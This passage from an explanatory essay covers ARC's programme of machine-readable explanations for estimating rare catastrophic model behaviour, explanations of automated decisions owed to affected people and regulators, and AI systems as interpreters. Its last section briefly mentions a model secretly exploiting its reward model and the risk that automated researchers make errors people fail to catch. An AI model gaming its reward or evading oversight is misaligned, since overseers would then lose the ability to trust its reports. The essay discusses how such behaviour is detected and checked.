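Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs. With no explanation, each output could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. Someone might notice that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. That observation takes 1 bit and reduces the surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits. On closer inspection, the circuit's bottom half is the exact negation of its top half. Checking this takes 23 bits in all and leaves no surprise, because either a statement or its negation is always true.

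ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes explanations that an algorithm would read and use to estimate, for instance, how often a model will cause a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so estimating it by running the model on random inputs would take around 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three events could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total. A person can follow that explanation easily, but ARC doesn't expect this to be possible for large networks, whose explanations might be as large as the networks themselves and just as incomprehensible to people.

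ARC requires an explanation to let an algorithm estimate the network's behaviour at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Explanations as large as the network seem to violate the requirement that an explanation compress what it explains, but a copy of the weights doesn't automatically meet ARC's requirement. Because an explanation could meet it by simply recording the right answer, ARC also requires good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

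The programme is still far from this goal. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for estimating a simple network's average output from its weights, without running it. In some tests, the method matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. But ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) explains that the method relies on the weights being random, as they are before training. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) describes tiny trained networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand one with 32 parameters, but have failed to fully understand one with 432.

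In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director estimates a roughly 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals in time. The director thinks good explanations very likely exist, but puts the chance that finding them is practical below 50%.

ARC hesitates to call this work interpretability. Bechtel and Abrahamsen would probably not call the result an explanation, since they require a representation that people can reason with. That may not matter to someone who only wants a reliable estimate of how often a model will fail.

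Such an estimate still depends on a definition of failure. In the toy task, everyone agrees on which number is largest, but people have no comparable definition of a catastrophe or of good behaviour. A researcher at ARC calls this the most neglected part of the programme. The researcher also discusses the hope of detecting when a model does well "for the wrong reasons". This goal sounds sensible in English, but nobody has turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture, so people can so far state it only in words.

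### Answering to outsiders

*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that automated systems increasingly make decisions that affect people's lives, yet their operation remains mostly unchecked. A regulator with technical staff could check much of it without verbal descriptions of features, by rerunning the calculation in a proof, repeating an ablation or counting a probe's errors on new cases. This would satisfy the demand that others be able to challenge an explanation. But the regulator would need a clear statement of what the developer had proved. A guarantee of high average accuracy, for example, could be true of a system that is usually wrong about a small group of people.

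When a system refuses someone a loan, telling them that feature 157 had a strength of 8 and lowered their score by 3 would not help them decide whether to object. If the lender said that the system had treated them as unemployed, they could produce a payslip. The explanation has to say what the system represented about them, and it has to be true. A plausible but false reason could lead them to correct something that had no effect on the decision.

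The lender could instead say that the system would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned 200 more a month. This answers one of Woodward's questions about how things would have been different, and the lender can test it by running the system again with the higher income. The statement has to be in words, but it describes only the input and the decision, not the system's features. Such statements won't settle every complaint. If the applicant suspects that the system worked out their ethnicity from their address, someone may have to examine its internal features and report in plain language what they represent.

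### AI systems as readers

In the audit of the altered Haiku model, the investigator that read the NLA's text was a language model. If AI systems do most of the interpreting, the case for words that people can understand may weaken. An AI system could work through a specification that would take a person years to read, and ARC's estimation algorithms would not need natural language at all. The limits of human memory and patience would no longer be a reason to want short phrases.

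However, most of today's AI investigators are language models, which work well with text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect agents to search, group and summarise NLA explanations from large numbers of activations. The words that work best for language models may not help people, as when "lack" made two models' answers shorter. Switching to AI readers could therefore reduce the need for descriptions that people can understand without reducing the use of words.

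People also have to decide whether to trust the AI system's conclusions. Researchers at Anthropic cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people's judgment is flawed and they miss the researchers' errors. ARC's executive director warns that people may struggle to understand AI systems' solutions in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to trust and use them.

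One reply is that people can often check a result without following the reasoning behind it, for example by running a proof checker or testing whether an account correctly predicts new interventions. This works when the claim is precise enough to test that way. A report that a model is secretly exploiting its reward model is harder to check mechanically. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 grade the agents' reports, but two of the researchers first graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted Claude's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs. They could do this because the agents had written the reports in English.
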